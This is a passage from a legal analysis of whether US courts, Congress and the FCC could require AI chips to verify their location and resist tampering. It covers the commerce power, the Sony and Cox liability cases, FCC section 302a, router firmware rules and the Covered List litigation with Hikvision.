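The opinion in *Darby* conceded that manufacture "is not of itself interstate commerce", but Justice Stone thought the point no longer mattered, for a practical reason. Most manufacturers make their goods without knowing where each piece will go, and separate local orders from distant ones afterwards. A federal rule covering only the lumber that would later leave Georgia would have been nearly impossible to follow. Chip makers are in the same situation today, because one production run supplies customers in every state.

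*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) shows how far Congress's power over interstate commerce now extends. Angel Raich and Diane Monson used marijuana on their doctors' recommendation, as California law allowed. Neither woman sold any or sent any out of the state, but federal agents destroyed the six plants Monson grew for herself. The Supreme Court still upheld the federal ban by six votes to three. It held that Congress may regulate local activity that belongs to an economic class of activities with a substantial effect on interstate commerce, and that courts may not exempt individual cases because they are trivial.

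The majority relied on an older case about a farmer who grew wheat for use on his own farm. High prices could draw such wheat into the market, and Congress could rationally believe the same of home-grown marijuana. The argument works at least as well for chips. A buyer in Texas can resell a chip to a smuggler, so Congress could rationally conclude that an exemption for local sales would undermine its export controls. Congress could even regulate a cloud company that designs chips for its own data centres and never sells them, though the sample rule covers only chips that are for sale.

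The commerce power has limits. The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes on guns near schools and on violence against women because neither regulated economic activity. But selling processors is plainly economic, so a chip maker would be unwise to base a legal challenge on the commerce clause.

The power discussed so far belongs to Congress, which can choose not to use it. If no statute delegates any of that power to an agency, a court might still act without a statute.

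### Asking a judge to redesign the machine

In 1976, Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax, an early video recorder, because people were using it to tape the studios' programmes from television. The studios sought nothing from the Betamax owners. They wanted damages from Sony and an injunction that would either stop sales or require Sony to make the machines incapable of recording copyrighted broadcasts. The second option would in effect have been a design mandate imposed by a court instead of an agency.

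The trial judge refused to grant an injunction because he thought it would deprive the public of lawful uses. He had also found no earlier case in which copyright owners had sued the makers and sellers of a machine like the Betamax. Some copyright owners were happy for people to tape their programmes. Sony's survey indicated that 7.3 per cent of all Betamax use was recording sports, and representatives of the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they had no objection. The appeals court held Sony liable, reasoning that virtually all television programming is copyrighted and that people bought the machine mainly to copy it. It suggested that Sony might pay the studios a continuing royalty.

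In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four. It borrowed a principle from patent law about "staple" articles, which are ordinary goods with many uses, such as typewriters or cameras. The seller of copying equipment is not liable for what buyers do with it if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax qualified because most owners used it for time-shifting, or recording a programme to watch once later, which the Court considered lawful.

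The majority also argued more generally that when a new technology upsets the balance between copyright owners and the public, Congress has the authority and institutional ability to weigh the competing interests. Judges, it said, should be slow to expand a statute whose drafters never considered the problem. Four justices dissented, and if one more had joined them, American courts might have begun routinely deciding which functions a machine could have.

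A general-purpose processor passes the *Sony* test far more easily than the Betamax did, since its lawful uses are almost unlimited. But a maker can still be liable because of its own conduct. Grokster distributed software that let people share files directly with one another, and marketed it to users of Napster, an earlier service best known for unlicensed music. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a company is liable if it distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". Under a footnote in the opinion that matters more for hardware, a company is not liable merely for failing to build in safeguards against infringement if its product has substantial lawful uses and there is no other evidence of bad intent.

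Lower courts continued to apply a looser standard, holding a company liable if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. A jury used that standard to award $1 billion against Cox, an internet provider that had kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the verdict. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a copyright owner must now prove intent, and can do so only by showing that the company encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing that some customers will break the law is not enough. Justice Thomas observed that when Congress makes one party liable for another's acts, it ordinarily does so expressly, and he declined to extend such liability beyond what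 *Sony* and *Grokster* already allowed. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but would have left room for other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting.

In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, the law professor Ronald Mann expects the case to come up in disputes about "errant AI actors". A company that sells processors to anyone, knowing that a few buyers will misuse them, looks much like Cox. The comparison is limited because these are copyright decisions, and a person injured by an AI system who sued a chip maker for negligence under state law would face different tests. Still, *Sony* is the closest the Supreme Court has come to considering a request for a court-ordered restriction on a general-purpose machine, and the majority left the problem to Congress.

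### What Congress gave the FCC in 1968

Congress took 34 years to extend its rules on radio interference from users to manufacturers. Under Section 301 of the Communications Act of 1934, nobody may "use or operate" a radio transmitter without a licence. That wording covers the person operating the transmitter, so a company could sell thousands of machines that disrupted the neighbours' reception, and the buyers would be held responsible.

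*Public Law 90-379* (1968) closed the gap by adding a new section, now numbered 302a. The law's title describes it as an act to let the FCC regulate the "manufacture, import, sale, shipment, or use" of devices that cause harmful interference to radio reception. A maker breaks the law by building a non-compliant device, even if nobody switches it on.

The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, lets the FCC make "reasonable regulations" on the "interference potential" of any device that can emit enough radio energy in operation to interfere harmfully with radio communication. The section covers almost anything electrical, at every step from the factory to the customer, but the rules must govern interference potential. Congress did not authorise the FCC to regulate other features of a device just because it emits radio energy.

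The same sentence opens by saying that the FCC may act "consistent with the public interest, convenience, and necessity". Grammatically, this phrase is a condition that an interference rule must satisfy. An advocate of a wider power might argue that it also authorizes security rules, since national security is surely in the public interest, but it would be strange if the phrase allowed rules about anything else the public might want. The FCC has since refused to approve some equipment on security grounds, with the support of later statutes.

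The word "reasonable" leaves the FCC some discretion on technical questions even after *Loper Bright*. A court would probably accept the FCC's view of how much stray energy is too much, but it would not accept that a chip's location is part of its interference potential merely because the agency said so.

Congress has amended the section twice in ways that support the narrow reading. The 1968 law covered only devices that emit interfering energy. It did not cover a badly shielded stereo that picked up a neighbour's legal transmission. Amateur radio operators often got the blame in such cases, and their association, the ARRL, lobbied Congress for a remedy. By the ARRL's account, manufacturers were "dead set" against it because they might have to add a $5 filter to each product. Several bills failed before President Reagan signed one in September 1982. It let the FCC set "minimum performance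 standards" for home electronic equipment to make it less susceptible to interference.

Those are the same words that the House had struck from the television tuner bill 20 years earlier. In 1982 Congress used them, but only for home equipment and only to deal with interference. The FCC then chose to rely on voluntary industry standards instead of writing rules. The ARRL reports that consumers began to see some built-in protection in the second half of the 1990s, though the voluntary standard still did not cover the worst cases near a full-power amateur station. An express power over design may therefore go unused for years. This one would not cover AI chips in data centres anyway, because they are not home electronics.

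In 1992 Congress gave the FCC 180 days to issue rules denying approval to radio scanners that could receive mobile telephone calls, or that a user could readily alter to do so. Makers therefore had to design scanners that resisted alteration by their owners. The obvious purpose was to protect callers from eavesdroppers, since a scanner that only listens does not cause interference. Congress wrote a separate subsection for this purpose, which is some evidence that "interference potential" did not already cover it, although Congress may only have wanted to force the agency to act.

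The FCC also limits how much radio energy a telephone may deliver to the body of the person holding it. These limits are unrelated to interference, but the agency can cite other statutes for them too.

### Computers as accidental transmitters

A computer emits radio waves because its circuits switch on and off in time with a clock. Each change of current radiates a little energy, and the wires and circuit boards act as crude antennas. The maker can reduce these emissions with shielding, filters and careful layout without changing what the computer does.

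The FCC has regulated weak radio emissions since 1938, when it decided that low-powered devices such as wireless record players could operate without individual licences if they caused no harmful interference. These rules became Part 15 of its regulations. In 1979 the agency adopted emission limits for computing equipment. The FCC's *Revision of Part 15 of the rules* (1987) describes these limits as applying to any computing device that used timing signals faster than 10,000 pulses a second. An AI chip today runs at more than a billion pulses a second. The 1987 document also proposed two terms that engineers still use. An intentional radiator, such as a cordless telephone, sends energy through the air on purpose, while an unintentional radiator, such as a computer, generates it for some other reason.

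The limits depend on where people will use the machine. Class A equipment is for business and industry only, and Class B equipment may go into homes. In 1987 a personal computer could feed at most 250 microvolts of radio noise back into the power line, while a Class A machine could feed back 1,000 microvolts at the lower frequencies and 3,000 at the higher ones. The FCC explained that business machines had not proved to be a major source of interference, partly because there were fewer of them and they were away from homes. A server full of AI chips falls into Class A, the group that, by the FCC's reasoning, gives less cause for concern about interference.

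The 1987 limits on the energy a home computer could emit through the air ranged from 100 to 200 microvolts per metre, measured three metres away, at frequencies from 30 to 960 megahertz. A laboratory can measure these emissions without knowing what program the computer is running. Part 15 treats machines with the same emissions alike, whether they are training an AI model or printing invoices.

The burden on a computer maker today is fairly light. It tests a sample against the limits, keeps the results, and includes with the product a declaration that names a responsible party in the United States. It doesn't normally need the FCC's permission to start selling. Any Wi-Fi or Bluetooth transmitter in the computer needs certification, which private bodies grant under the FCC's supervision, as section 302a allows. The rules generally apply to finished equipment, so the company that builds a server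 has to meet them, but the designer of the bare chip inside it usually does not.

The FCC pursues makers who break these rules. In the FCC's *ASUSTeK Computer Inc* (2014), the Taiwanese company admitted that it had marketed non-compliant wireless devices, including the Eee Pad Slider tablet. It agreed to pay $240,000 and follow a compliance plan for more than three years. Buyers of the tablet were not liable. The FCC dealt with one company instead of tracking down each tablet, an advantage Congress gave it in 1968.

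### The router rules and TP-Link

Part 15 came closest to the sample rule in 2014, when the FCC revised its requirements for Wi-Fi equipment in the 5 GHz band. Routers share parts of that band with weather radars near airports, so they have to monitor for radar and move to another channel when they detect it. But software controls the radio in a modern router, and an owner who installs different software may switch off the radar detection or turn up the power.

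The 2014 rule therefore required makers to build in security features so that nobody else could reprogram a device to transmit outside the limits that the FCC had approved. Makers could choose the method, such as having the router check a digital signature before it accepted new software, or putting a code in the hardware for the software to verify. They had to describe the method when they applied for certification. The FCC thus required makers to protect what is in effect a small computer against tampering by its owner, and it did so without any new statute.

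Its justification was interference, and the case of TP-Link, a large router manufacturer, shows how important that justification was. Some of the company's models let the user change the country code. Countries permit different power levels, so a user in Ohio could select another country and make the router transmit on certain channels at a higher power than American rules allow. This violated an older rule for the 2.4 GHz band. TP-Link stopped selling the offending models, issued new software for those already in people's homes, and in 2016 agreed to pay $200,000.

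To meet the 5 GHz rules, TP-Link also used its new software to block owners from installing any third-party software, Ars Technica reported, citing the settlement. Many owners replace a router's software for reasons unrelated to transmission power, such as better security. The FCC objected that the company had gone too far. According to CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016), the settlement included a novel provision in which TP-Link agreed to work with outside software developers and chip makers so that customers could install third-party software while the router still met the FCC's security requirements.

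CommLawBlog wondered whether a company could open a router to outside software and still lock the frequencies, the power and the radar detection. Some of TP-Link's competitors evidently thought so. Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* reports that Linksys used the new rules as a marketing opportunity, promising to keep supporting customers who modified its routers, and that Asus made a similar promise. But locking the whole machine is often the cheapest way to comply with a rule that protects one function. Makers of AI chips would have the same incentive, and also a commercial one, since a locked chip keeps customers dependent on the maker's own software.

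The episode is a limited precedent because TP-Link settled. No judge considered whether section 302a supports the 2014 rule, though it probably does, since the rule is directly connected to interference. No judge considered whether the FCC could have ordered TP-Link to accept third-party software, either. TP-Link's agreement to do so doesn't establish that the FCC had that power, because a company that wants to end an investigation may accept terms the agency could not have imposed.

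### The sample rule under section 302a

An AI chip gives off radio energy whenever it runs, so the FCC would not have to show that the chip is communicating, which was the obstacle in the broadcast flag case. The statutory section applies to manufacture and sale, so the FCC could also act against the maker. The router rule is a precedent for requiring a security feature. The FCC may therefore tell a computer maker what to build, though that is not the only question.

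The location duty looks like the more promising half of the rule, because the FCC already requires some devices to know where they are. A high-powered Wi-Fi access point in the 6 GHz band must determine its position and send it to an automated system, which replies with a list of the frequencies the device may use there. This protects microwave links that other companies operate nearby, since whether the access point causes interference depends on where it is. The difficulty is that a location duty for processors would not serve this purpose, because a processor in a metal cabinet leaks the same small amount of energy in Virginia as in Singapore.

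To support the shutdown duty, the FCC could argue that an owner who alters a chip's firmware might raise its clock speed or voltage and so increase its emissions. That possibility would justify a lock on those settings, like the lock on a router's transmission power, but not disabling a chip because somebody had opened its enclosure to steal the key it uses to prove its location. Even the narrower lock might be hard to defend as a "reasonable" regulation, given the FCC's finding that business computers rarely cause trouble.

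Using interference as a pretext would be riskier for the agency than for Congress, because *Darby* put Congress's motives beyond the courts' reach, while an agency has to give its real reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent back the Commerce Department's plan for a citizenship question in the census after concluding that the stated reason was contrived. A rule on AI chips would risk the same result if officials gave speeches about smuggling but based the legal justification on radio noise.

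Section 302a also exempts devices for the US government's use and devices that a company makes solely for export. The export exception reflects Congress's concern in 1968 with American radio reception, which gave it no reason to care about interference in other countries. The exception is a problem for anyone worried about chips going abroad, because the section could not support the export version of the sample rule for chips built only for foreign customers. A maker that sold one design at home and abroad could not use the exception, but it could create a separate product line for export to qualify.

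Section 302a alone could not authorize either half of the sample rule. It does authorize the approval system that transmitters and many other devices must go through before they can be sold in the United States, and Congress can add conditions to that system. Congress did so for scanners in 1992 with a few lines of text, so the FCC did not have to justify a rule against eavesdropping as a way to prevent interference.

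## How the FCC came to ban devices for the chips inside them

In November 2021 Congress told the FCC to stop approving communications equipment that the government had judged a threat to national security, regardless of how much radio interference the equipment caused. By October 2026 the FCC was rejecting products because of who had made a chip inside them. The FCC expanded its grounds for rejection from interference to chips in several small steps, and Congress clearly ordered only some of them.

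### A gate in front of the market

Equipment authorization lets the FCC control which products enter the market. If the agency refuses to authorize a product, nobody may lawfully import or sell it in the United States, whether it needs outside certification or only the maker's own declaration.

Before 2022 a company could get FCC approval for any product that met the technical rules, even if American security agencies distrusted the company. The government first restricted such companies by limiting how public money could be spent. A 2018 defence act barred federal agencies from buying certain equipment made by five Chinese firms: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. In 2019 the FCC stopped telephone and internet companies from spending FCC subsidies on suppliers it considered a threat, starting with Huawei and ZTE.

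The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, or Secure Networks Act, became law in March 2020 and made the system permanent. It requires the FCC to publish the Covered List, a list of communications equipment and services that pose an "unacceptable risk" to national security or to the safety of Americans. The FCC publishes the list but doesn't choose what goes on it. As the FCC (2022) explained in a later order, a listing has to come from one of four sources:

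- an interagency body in the executive branch with expertise in national security;
- the Commerce Department, under its supply-chain programme;
- the 2018 defence act itself;
- a national security agency, such as the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security.

The FCC must accept a finding from any of these sources, and it can't add anything without one.

At first, a listing only stopped carriers from buying the equipment with subsidies; they could still buy it with their own money. In June 2021 the FCC proposed to close that gap by refusing to authorize any equipment on the list. Some commenters doubted that any statute allowed this. NTCA, an association of rural telephone and broadband companies, argued that section 302a limited the approval system to interference. Five months after the proposal, Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act. The Act cited the proposal by docket number and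 gave the FCC one year to adopt rules under which it would "no longer review or approve" applications for listed equipment. The FCC adopted those rules in November 2022.

### The FCC's two grounds for the ban

The FCC could have defended its 2022 order with the Secure Equipment Act alone, which it called "express authority". But the FCC also argued that older statutes had allowed the ban all along:

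- section 302a, the interference provision, because rules under it must be "consistent with the public interest" and national security is in the public interest;
- section 303 of the Communications Act, which lets the agency regulate radio apparatus with respect to its "external effects" and tells it to encourage the "more effective use of radio";
- the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, a 1994 wiretapping statute known as CALEA, which requires carriers to prevent unlawful interception on their networks;
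- ancillary jurisdiction, to help carry out these other provisions.

The FCC also argued that its critics' position defied common sense, because it would require the FCC to approve a device for use in the United States even after a security agency had found the device dangerous.

The older statutes hardly mattered in 2022 because Congress had ordered the ban. But the Secure Equipment Act only requires the FCC to refuse equipment on the list, so the older statutes matter a great deal to anyone who wants the agency to go further. If they give the FCC a general power to regulate hardware in the public interest, that power would not be limited to listed equipment.

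### The first Hikvision case

The security camera makers Hikvision and Dahua challenged the order. Their cameras were on the list only for certain uses, such as guarding critical infrastructure, but the FCC would not approve any of them until it accepted a plan to prevent those uses. The companies argued that their cameras were not "communications equipment" under the Secure Networks Act and should never have been on the list. According to Communications Litigation Today's *Dahua, Hikvision Raise FCC Deference Issues in 'Covered List' Appeal* (2023), they also objected to the FCC's use of the 1968 interference provision.

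In *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Pan, 2024), the D.C. Circuit held that Congress had already settled whether the cameras belonged on the list. The court reasoned that Congress ratified the list when it passed the Secure Equipment Act, because the cameras were already on the published list and the FCC's proposal had named both companies. Even if the FCC had made a mistake in compiling the list, the court held, Congress could approve afterwards what it could have authorized beforehand.

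This reasoning covers only entries that were on the list in November 2021. The FCC won the case without establishing that it has a security power of its own. In a footnote, the court declined to express a view on the FCC's authority under the Secure Networks Act. It also did not decide whether section 302a would have supported the ban without further action by Congress.

The companies did win on the meaning of "critical infrastructure". The FCC had included anything "connected to" 16 sectors of the economy or 55 national functions, such as supplying water. The companies said this could cover coffee shops, used car lots and dry cleaners. At the hearing, the agency could not name any infrastructure that the definition excluded, and the court threw it out as arbitrary. An agency that issued the sample rule would face the same scrutiny over how it defined "AI chip" or "data centre", even if a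 statute plainly authorized the rule.

### From radio modules to any chip

The 2022 order applied to finished equipment and left component parts for later. In October 2025 the FCC began with modular transmitters, self-contained radios that need only power and an input signal. A manufacturer can buy one that already has FCC approval and put it in a laptop or a household appliance, often without seeking further approval for the radio. A listed company's module could therefore reach American homes inside another company's branded product. The FCC decided to refuse approval to any device containing a module that is listed equipment. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, objected that neither the Secure Networks Act nor the Secure Equipment Act extends to components, and Hikvision and Dahua agreed. However, the FCC already approves modules as separate products.

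The FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), adopted in July, went much further. The FCC will now refuse to approve a device that contains a logic-bearing component from a listed company if it would refuse the same device made by that company. For example, it will not approve an American firm's router built around a Huawei processor, because it does not approve Huawei's own routers.

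A logic-bearing component is a part that processes information, such as a chip. The FCC adapted its definition from the Part 15 definition of a digital device. The FCC's definition covers any part, including an integrated circuit, that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second, as well as parts that use radio-frequency energy to process data. It excludes brackets, simple resistors, plain battery cells and bare motors, but it probably covers the circuit board that controls a motor.

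The FCC argued that a compromised chip can undermine everything built on it. A chip may run its own code beneath the operating system, where antivirus software is not designed to scan. A hidden function could copy or reroute data, or stay inactive for years until someone triggers it. Engineers can often patch faulty software, but a malicious circuit may remain for as long as the device is in use, and buyers cannot tell from the brand whether a device contains one.

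The agency did not adopt broader proposals to ban software or firmware from listed companies, or components from every company subject to a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. It also declined a request to list the semiconductor makers that a later defence act had excluded from government purchasing, because it cannot add companies on its own initiative. Devices that already had approval could stay on sale.

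The rule took effect on 13 October 2026, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The following week the FCC barred two products from sale because they contained parts from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary. Wiley notes that no central list identifies the companies whose parts trigger the ban. Because listings extend to subsidiaries and affiliates, manufacturers have to trace their suppliers' ownership themselves.

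### A security power of the FCC's own

The Secure Equipment Act applies to equipment "on the list", and the American firm's router is not on it. Perhaps for that reason, the FCC described its 2026 rule as "generally consistent" with the two security statutes and claimed "independent authority" under the Communications Act. It cited sections 302a and 303, with CALEA in support. The agency therefore claims that it can keep hardware off the market for security reasons without relying on the Secure Equipment Act.

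The FCC's *Brief for Respondents* (2026), filed in a second case brought by Hikvision, sets out the theory most fully. The FCC contends that the phrase "interference potential" in section 302a only identifies which devices the section covers, and that the agency may regulate covered devices for any reason that serves the public interest, as long as the regulation is reasonable.

Court decisions give the theory some support. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that parts of section 303 "preclude the notion" that the FCC may deal only with technical and engineering problems. More recently, appeals courts have upheld FCC decisions that excluded Chinese telephone companies from the American market on security grounds, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the 2019 rule on subsidies. But those recent cases concerned companies that wanted to carry Americans' communications or carriers that wanted public money,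 and judges have long accepted that the FCC may consider the public interest in such decisions. The recent cases do not establish that the agency may regulate a machine for any public purpose because it gives off radio waves.

The wording of section 302a is a serious problem for the FCC's reading. The section separately describes the devices it covers as those capable of emitting enough energy to interfere, so "interference potential" would add nothing if it only identified the same devices. The 1992 provision on radio scanners also counts against the FCC's reading. "External effects" is a broader phrase, but it appears in a clause about the purity and sharpness of radio emissions, which is a strange place for Congress to have put a power over espionage.

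CALEA gives the FCC a clearer security purpose but covers less hardware. As Hikvision points out, the duty to prevent unlawful interception falls on carriers, not manufacturers. The FCC replies that carriers can't keep their networks safe if unsafe equipment is on sale. This argument is plausible for a router that a customer connects to a carrier's network, but much less so for an AI chip used for computation in a data centre.

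The FCC says the threshold of 9,000 pulses a second keeps its component rule within its authority under section 302a, because that is the lowest frequency at which it regulates interference. The threshold excludes screws and glue, but every modern processor exceeds it.

Judges often defer to the government on whether a product threatens national security, and in the first Hikvision case, Judge Pan counted this as a further reason to uphold the listing. But since *Loper Bright*, judges have to decide for themselves what Congress meant when it passed section 302a in 1968. Even if a security agency knows whether a Huawei processor is dangerous, its expertise doesn't extend to interpreting the statute.

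### What industry objected to

CTIA, which represents wireless companies, told the FCC that "logic-bearing" was too vague for a manufacturer to know which parts to avoid. It also wanted the rule to cover only parts that can redirect users' data or make it visible. The agency wrote its detailed definition to address the vagueness. It rejected the narrower scope because the Secure Networks Act also covers equipment "otherwise posing an unacceptable risk", and because a chip that never handles user data could still shut a network down.

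Device makers also complained about the cost of tracing parts. The FCC thought manufacturers should bear the one-time cost of checking their suppliers, since buyers cannot inspect the chips inside a finished device. It noted that federal guidance already recommends keeping a bill of materials, a record of each product's components.

The 2026 order also makes online marketplaces responsible for unapproved devices that other companies sell through their sites, and requires them to display the FCC's identification number for certified products. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objected that a marketplace can check whether a number exists but can't reliably match it to the product across millions of listings. The National Retail Federation and other trade groups argued that the FCC has no authority over a site that never owns the goods. They cited recent Supreme Court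 decisions, including the *Cox* decision on internet providers, that refused to hold companies liable for other people's wrongs.

The FCC's answer on *Cox* is convincing. Section 302a forbids anyone to "offer for sale" a device that breaks the rules, so a marketplace that lists one is responsible for its own conduct. AI chip makers should expect the same answer. *Cox* may help them when a copyright owner sues over what customers did with their chips, but it is no defence against a regulator with a statute that covers making or selling the chips.

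### The second Hikvision case

The October 2025 order also let the FCC stop the import and sale of listed equipment it had already approved. To do so, the agency must publish a notice, take comments for at least 30 days and weigh the economic effects. Owners may keep using equipment they have already bought. Hikvision petitioned the D.C. Circuit in December 2025. According to the FCC, the company's sole argument is that approval decisions must depend only on interference, a question the court did not have to answer in 2024.

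Hikvision argues that Congress would have had no reason to pass the Secure Equipment Act if the FCC had always held a security power. The agency replies that Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt. It points to its 2019 rule on subsidies, which the Fifth Circuit upheld under older statutes even though Congress had since enacted a similar ban. The reply is fair, but it shows only that the Secure Equipment Act is compatible with an earlier power. Hikvision also told the court that Congress had not authorized the FCC to pull approved equipment off the market (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says*).

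The FCC has changed how it describes the Secure Equipment Act. In 2022 it spoke of "express authority", but in its April 2026 brief it conceded that the Act "is not phrased as an explicit grant". It now argues that by ordering it to refuse listed equipment, Congress confirmed that its existing powers extend to national security. This argument is more useful to the FCC because it could support rules that Congress did not order, such as the component rule. It is also riskier, because that rule will be vulnerable if judges find that the older powers never extended that far.

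The court could rule for the FCC without deciding any of this. The FCC argues that Hikvision had suffered no injury when it sued, because the agency had not yet applied the procedure to any product. It also argues that the 2024 decision settles the matter, and that the Secure Equipment Act expressly leaves it free to adopt rules on revoking past approvals. The FCC (2026) has since used the procedure against older listed equipment, but not against anything added to the list in 2025 or 2026.

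The judges heard the case in October 2026 and "did not seem persuaded" by Hikvision, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*. No decision had been reported by early December. For general-purpose hardware, the court's reasoning will matter more than who wins. If the court relies on the Secure Equipment Act or finds that Hikvision had no right to sue, the FCC's broader theory will remain untested, but if it accepts the FCC's reading of section 302a, the agency will have a basis for regulating almost any electronic product.

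### Whole classes of foreign goods

Until December 2025, every entry on the Covered List depended on who had made or supplied the product. That month the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components, following a determination by an interagency body. It added foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026. It later added power inverters that feed electricity into the grid, as well as advanced robots, including humanoids, according to Law360's *Humanoids, Other Robotics Added To FCC's Nat'l Security List*. A drone maker in an allied country now faces the same barrier as one in China, even if no official has found fault with its products.

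Companies can get around the ban with a conditional approval from the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) or the Department of Homeland Security. According to *Covered List Roundup*, an applicant must commit to a plan for moving the product's manufacture to the United States. The FCC cites approvals for drones from SiFly Aviation and for routers from Netgear, Adtran and Amazon's eero brand, though the router approvals have time limits. The FCC has also exempted certain drones until January 2028, including those on a military list of cleared models and those that qualify as American-made under federal purchasing rules.

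These broad listings soon caused a problem because the 2025 rules barred makers from modifying an approved product that had since become covered, even to update its software. Millions of routers already in use might have gone without security fixes. The FCC suspended that part of its rules, and the suspension now runs until 2029. It also gave some router suppliers a year to substitute hardware parts that were in short supply. The sample rule would need to allow for repairs and updates from the beginning, especially for a chip designed to shut down when it detects a change.

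The component rule does not apply to these class-wide entries, so it does not cover a processor whose maker also produces routers abroad unless that maker is itself on the list.

The Chinese drone maker DJI has asked the Ninth Circuit to strike down the FCC's listing of its products (Dreid, 2026, *DJI Asks 9th Circ. To Strike Down FCC 'Covered List' Ruling*). The government asked the court to dismiss the case, and DJI filed its *Petitioners' Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026) in April. The listing came after November 2021, so the FCC cannot win simply by showing, as it did against Hikvision, that Congress ratified the list as it stood that month.

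### Whether an approval could require a feature

For a company that assembles routers, the component rule already works somewhat like a design mandate, because the product must lack certain chips and the company can return to the market by replacing them. But the rule excludes chips based on who made them and sets no requirements for what they do. HiSilicon cannot make its chips acceptable by redesigning them, even though a chip from another company that does the same thing is acceptable. The sample rule would apply to chips based on what they do, whoever made them.

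Conditional approvals offer a more promising route. A security agency could determine that all foreign-made AI servers pose an unacceptable risk, except those with a conditional approval. The departments could then grant approvals only to makers whose chips verify their location and resist tampering. The Secure Networks Act does not mention conditional approvals, which exist because the determinations exempt products that receive them, so the departments have some room to choose the terms. Because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, such terms could affect most of the market.

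Legally, this would be a licence condition rather than a design mandate, because it would bind only companies that needed the approval. A maker could avoid it by building both its chips and its servers in the United States. A chip made in Arizona is as easy to smuggle as one made in Taiwan, so this exception makes little sense for a safety rule, though it suits a policy of bringing factories home.

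The Secure Networks Act also covers only "communications equipment or service", which it defines as something "essential to the provision of advanced communications service", in practice broadband. A router clearly meets this definition, but an AI server may not, even though some network operators use AI to run their systems. Hikvision argued that its cameras fell outside the definition, and the D.C. Circuit left the question unresolved. The FCC has listed inverters and robots, which suggests that it reads the definition broadly, but a court could disagree.

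The terms of an approval would also have to address the risk that justified the listing. Tamper resistance might meet that test, since a chip that detects alteration is less likely to contain something hostile added after it left the factory. Location verification is harder to defend because it addresses the risk that an adversary will obtain the chip, while the Covered List has mostly addressed the risk that an adversary has already compromised equipment Americans use. The Act's reference to anything "otherwise posing an unacceptable risk" might be broad enough to cover both, but the government would have to explain why, which it has not yet had to do.

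Even a successful scheme would do little against smuggling. The FCC controls what enters the American market, so it could not stop a chip that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia without passing through the United States. The agency also could not start the process itself, because it needs a determination from another part of the government. Some in the trade already see the Covered List as a rival to the Commerce Department's supply-chain programme. Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the FCC's recent rules raise serious questions about the future of the Commerce office that runs that programme.

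### AI chips and the approval of servers

The FCC's approval rules usually apply to a finished server, not to the bare AI chip inside it. The 2026 rule follows this pattern by applying to components inside communications equipment that needs FCC authorization. An AI chip is a logic-bearing component, but that alone does not require its designer to seek approval.

The component rule would bar an American server containing a Huawei AI chip only if the FCC would have barred the same server had Huawei made it. Huawei's original listing covers telecommunications and video surveillance equipment, so the outcome depends on whether a machine for training AI models counts as telecommunications equipment. The FCC agreed with two scholars at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, about the dangers of hidden components, and noted their view that the risks are "particularly pronounced with data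 centers". It may therefore interpret the category broadly.

The FCC could soon have more influence over servers. It asks, in the proposals that accompany its 2026 order, whether makers should have to register products that they now approve by their own declaration, and whether approvals should expire after a fixed term. Registration would let the agency see which server models are on sale. Expiry would require makers to renew their approvals regularly, and the FCC could then apply any new conditions it had the power to impose, though neither change would give it that power.

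### The broadcast flag ruling and section 302a

Hikvision cites the 2005 broadcast flag decision against the FCC. The FCC answers that the case concerned what recorders did after a transmission had ended, whereas the Covered List rules govern whether devices that emit radio energy may be imported and sold. The distinction is sound on its own terms, because the flag case did not involve section 302a.

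But the FCC's broad reading of section 302a would have made the flag case unnecessary, because the televisions and computers in that case also emitted radio energy. If the agency may regulate any such device in the public interest, it could have ordered the flag under section 302a by finding that viewers benefit when studios keep their best programmes on free television. Instead, it relied only on its ancillary jurisdiction.

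The same reading would cover both halves of the sample rule, since an AI chip emits radio energy while it calculates, and the FCC could call location checks and tamper detection reasonable protections for national security. A court that followed the 2005 opinion would ask why the FCC had not recognized such a broad power earlier. The FCC could point to Congress's approval of the Covered List bans, but Congress approved only the refusal of equipment that security officials had found dangerous, not rules on what every other chip must do.

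## Statutes that order a specific feature, and how they treat computers

When Congress wants a machine to have a particular function, it usually passes a law that names the machine and the function. It did so in the 1962 Act on television tuners and at least six more times between 1990 and 1998. These later laws dealt with unrelated problems, from music copying to wiretaps. Computers were beginning to do the work of televisions, recorders and telephones, so most of the drafters had to decide whether to cover computers too.

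| Law | Feature | Devices covered | Agency's discretion | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television Decoder Circuitry Act, 1990 | Display of closed captions | Televisions with screens of 13 inches or more | FCC sets display standards and adapts them to new technology | At first, only those sold with a television tuner and a large enough screen; a 2010 Act added most devices that play video |
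| Audio Home Recording Act, 1992 | A block on making copies of copies | Digital audio recorders for consumers | Commerce Department may certify alternative systems | Excluded |
| Scanner provision, 1992 | No reception of cellular calls, and no easy way to add it | Scanning radio receivers | Very little: FCC must refuse approval | Not mentioned |
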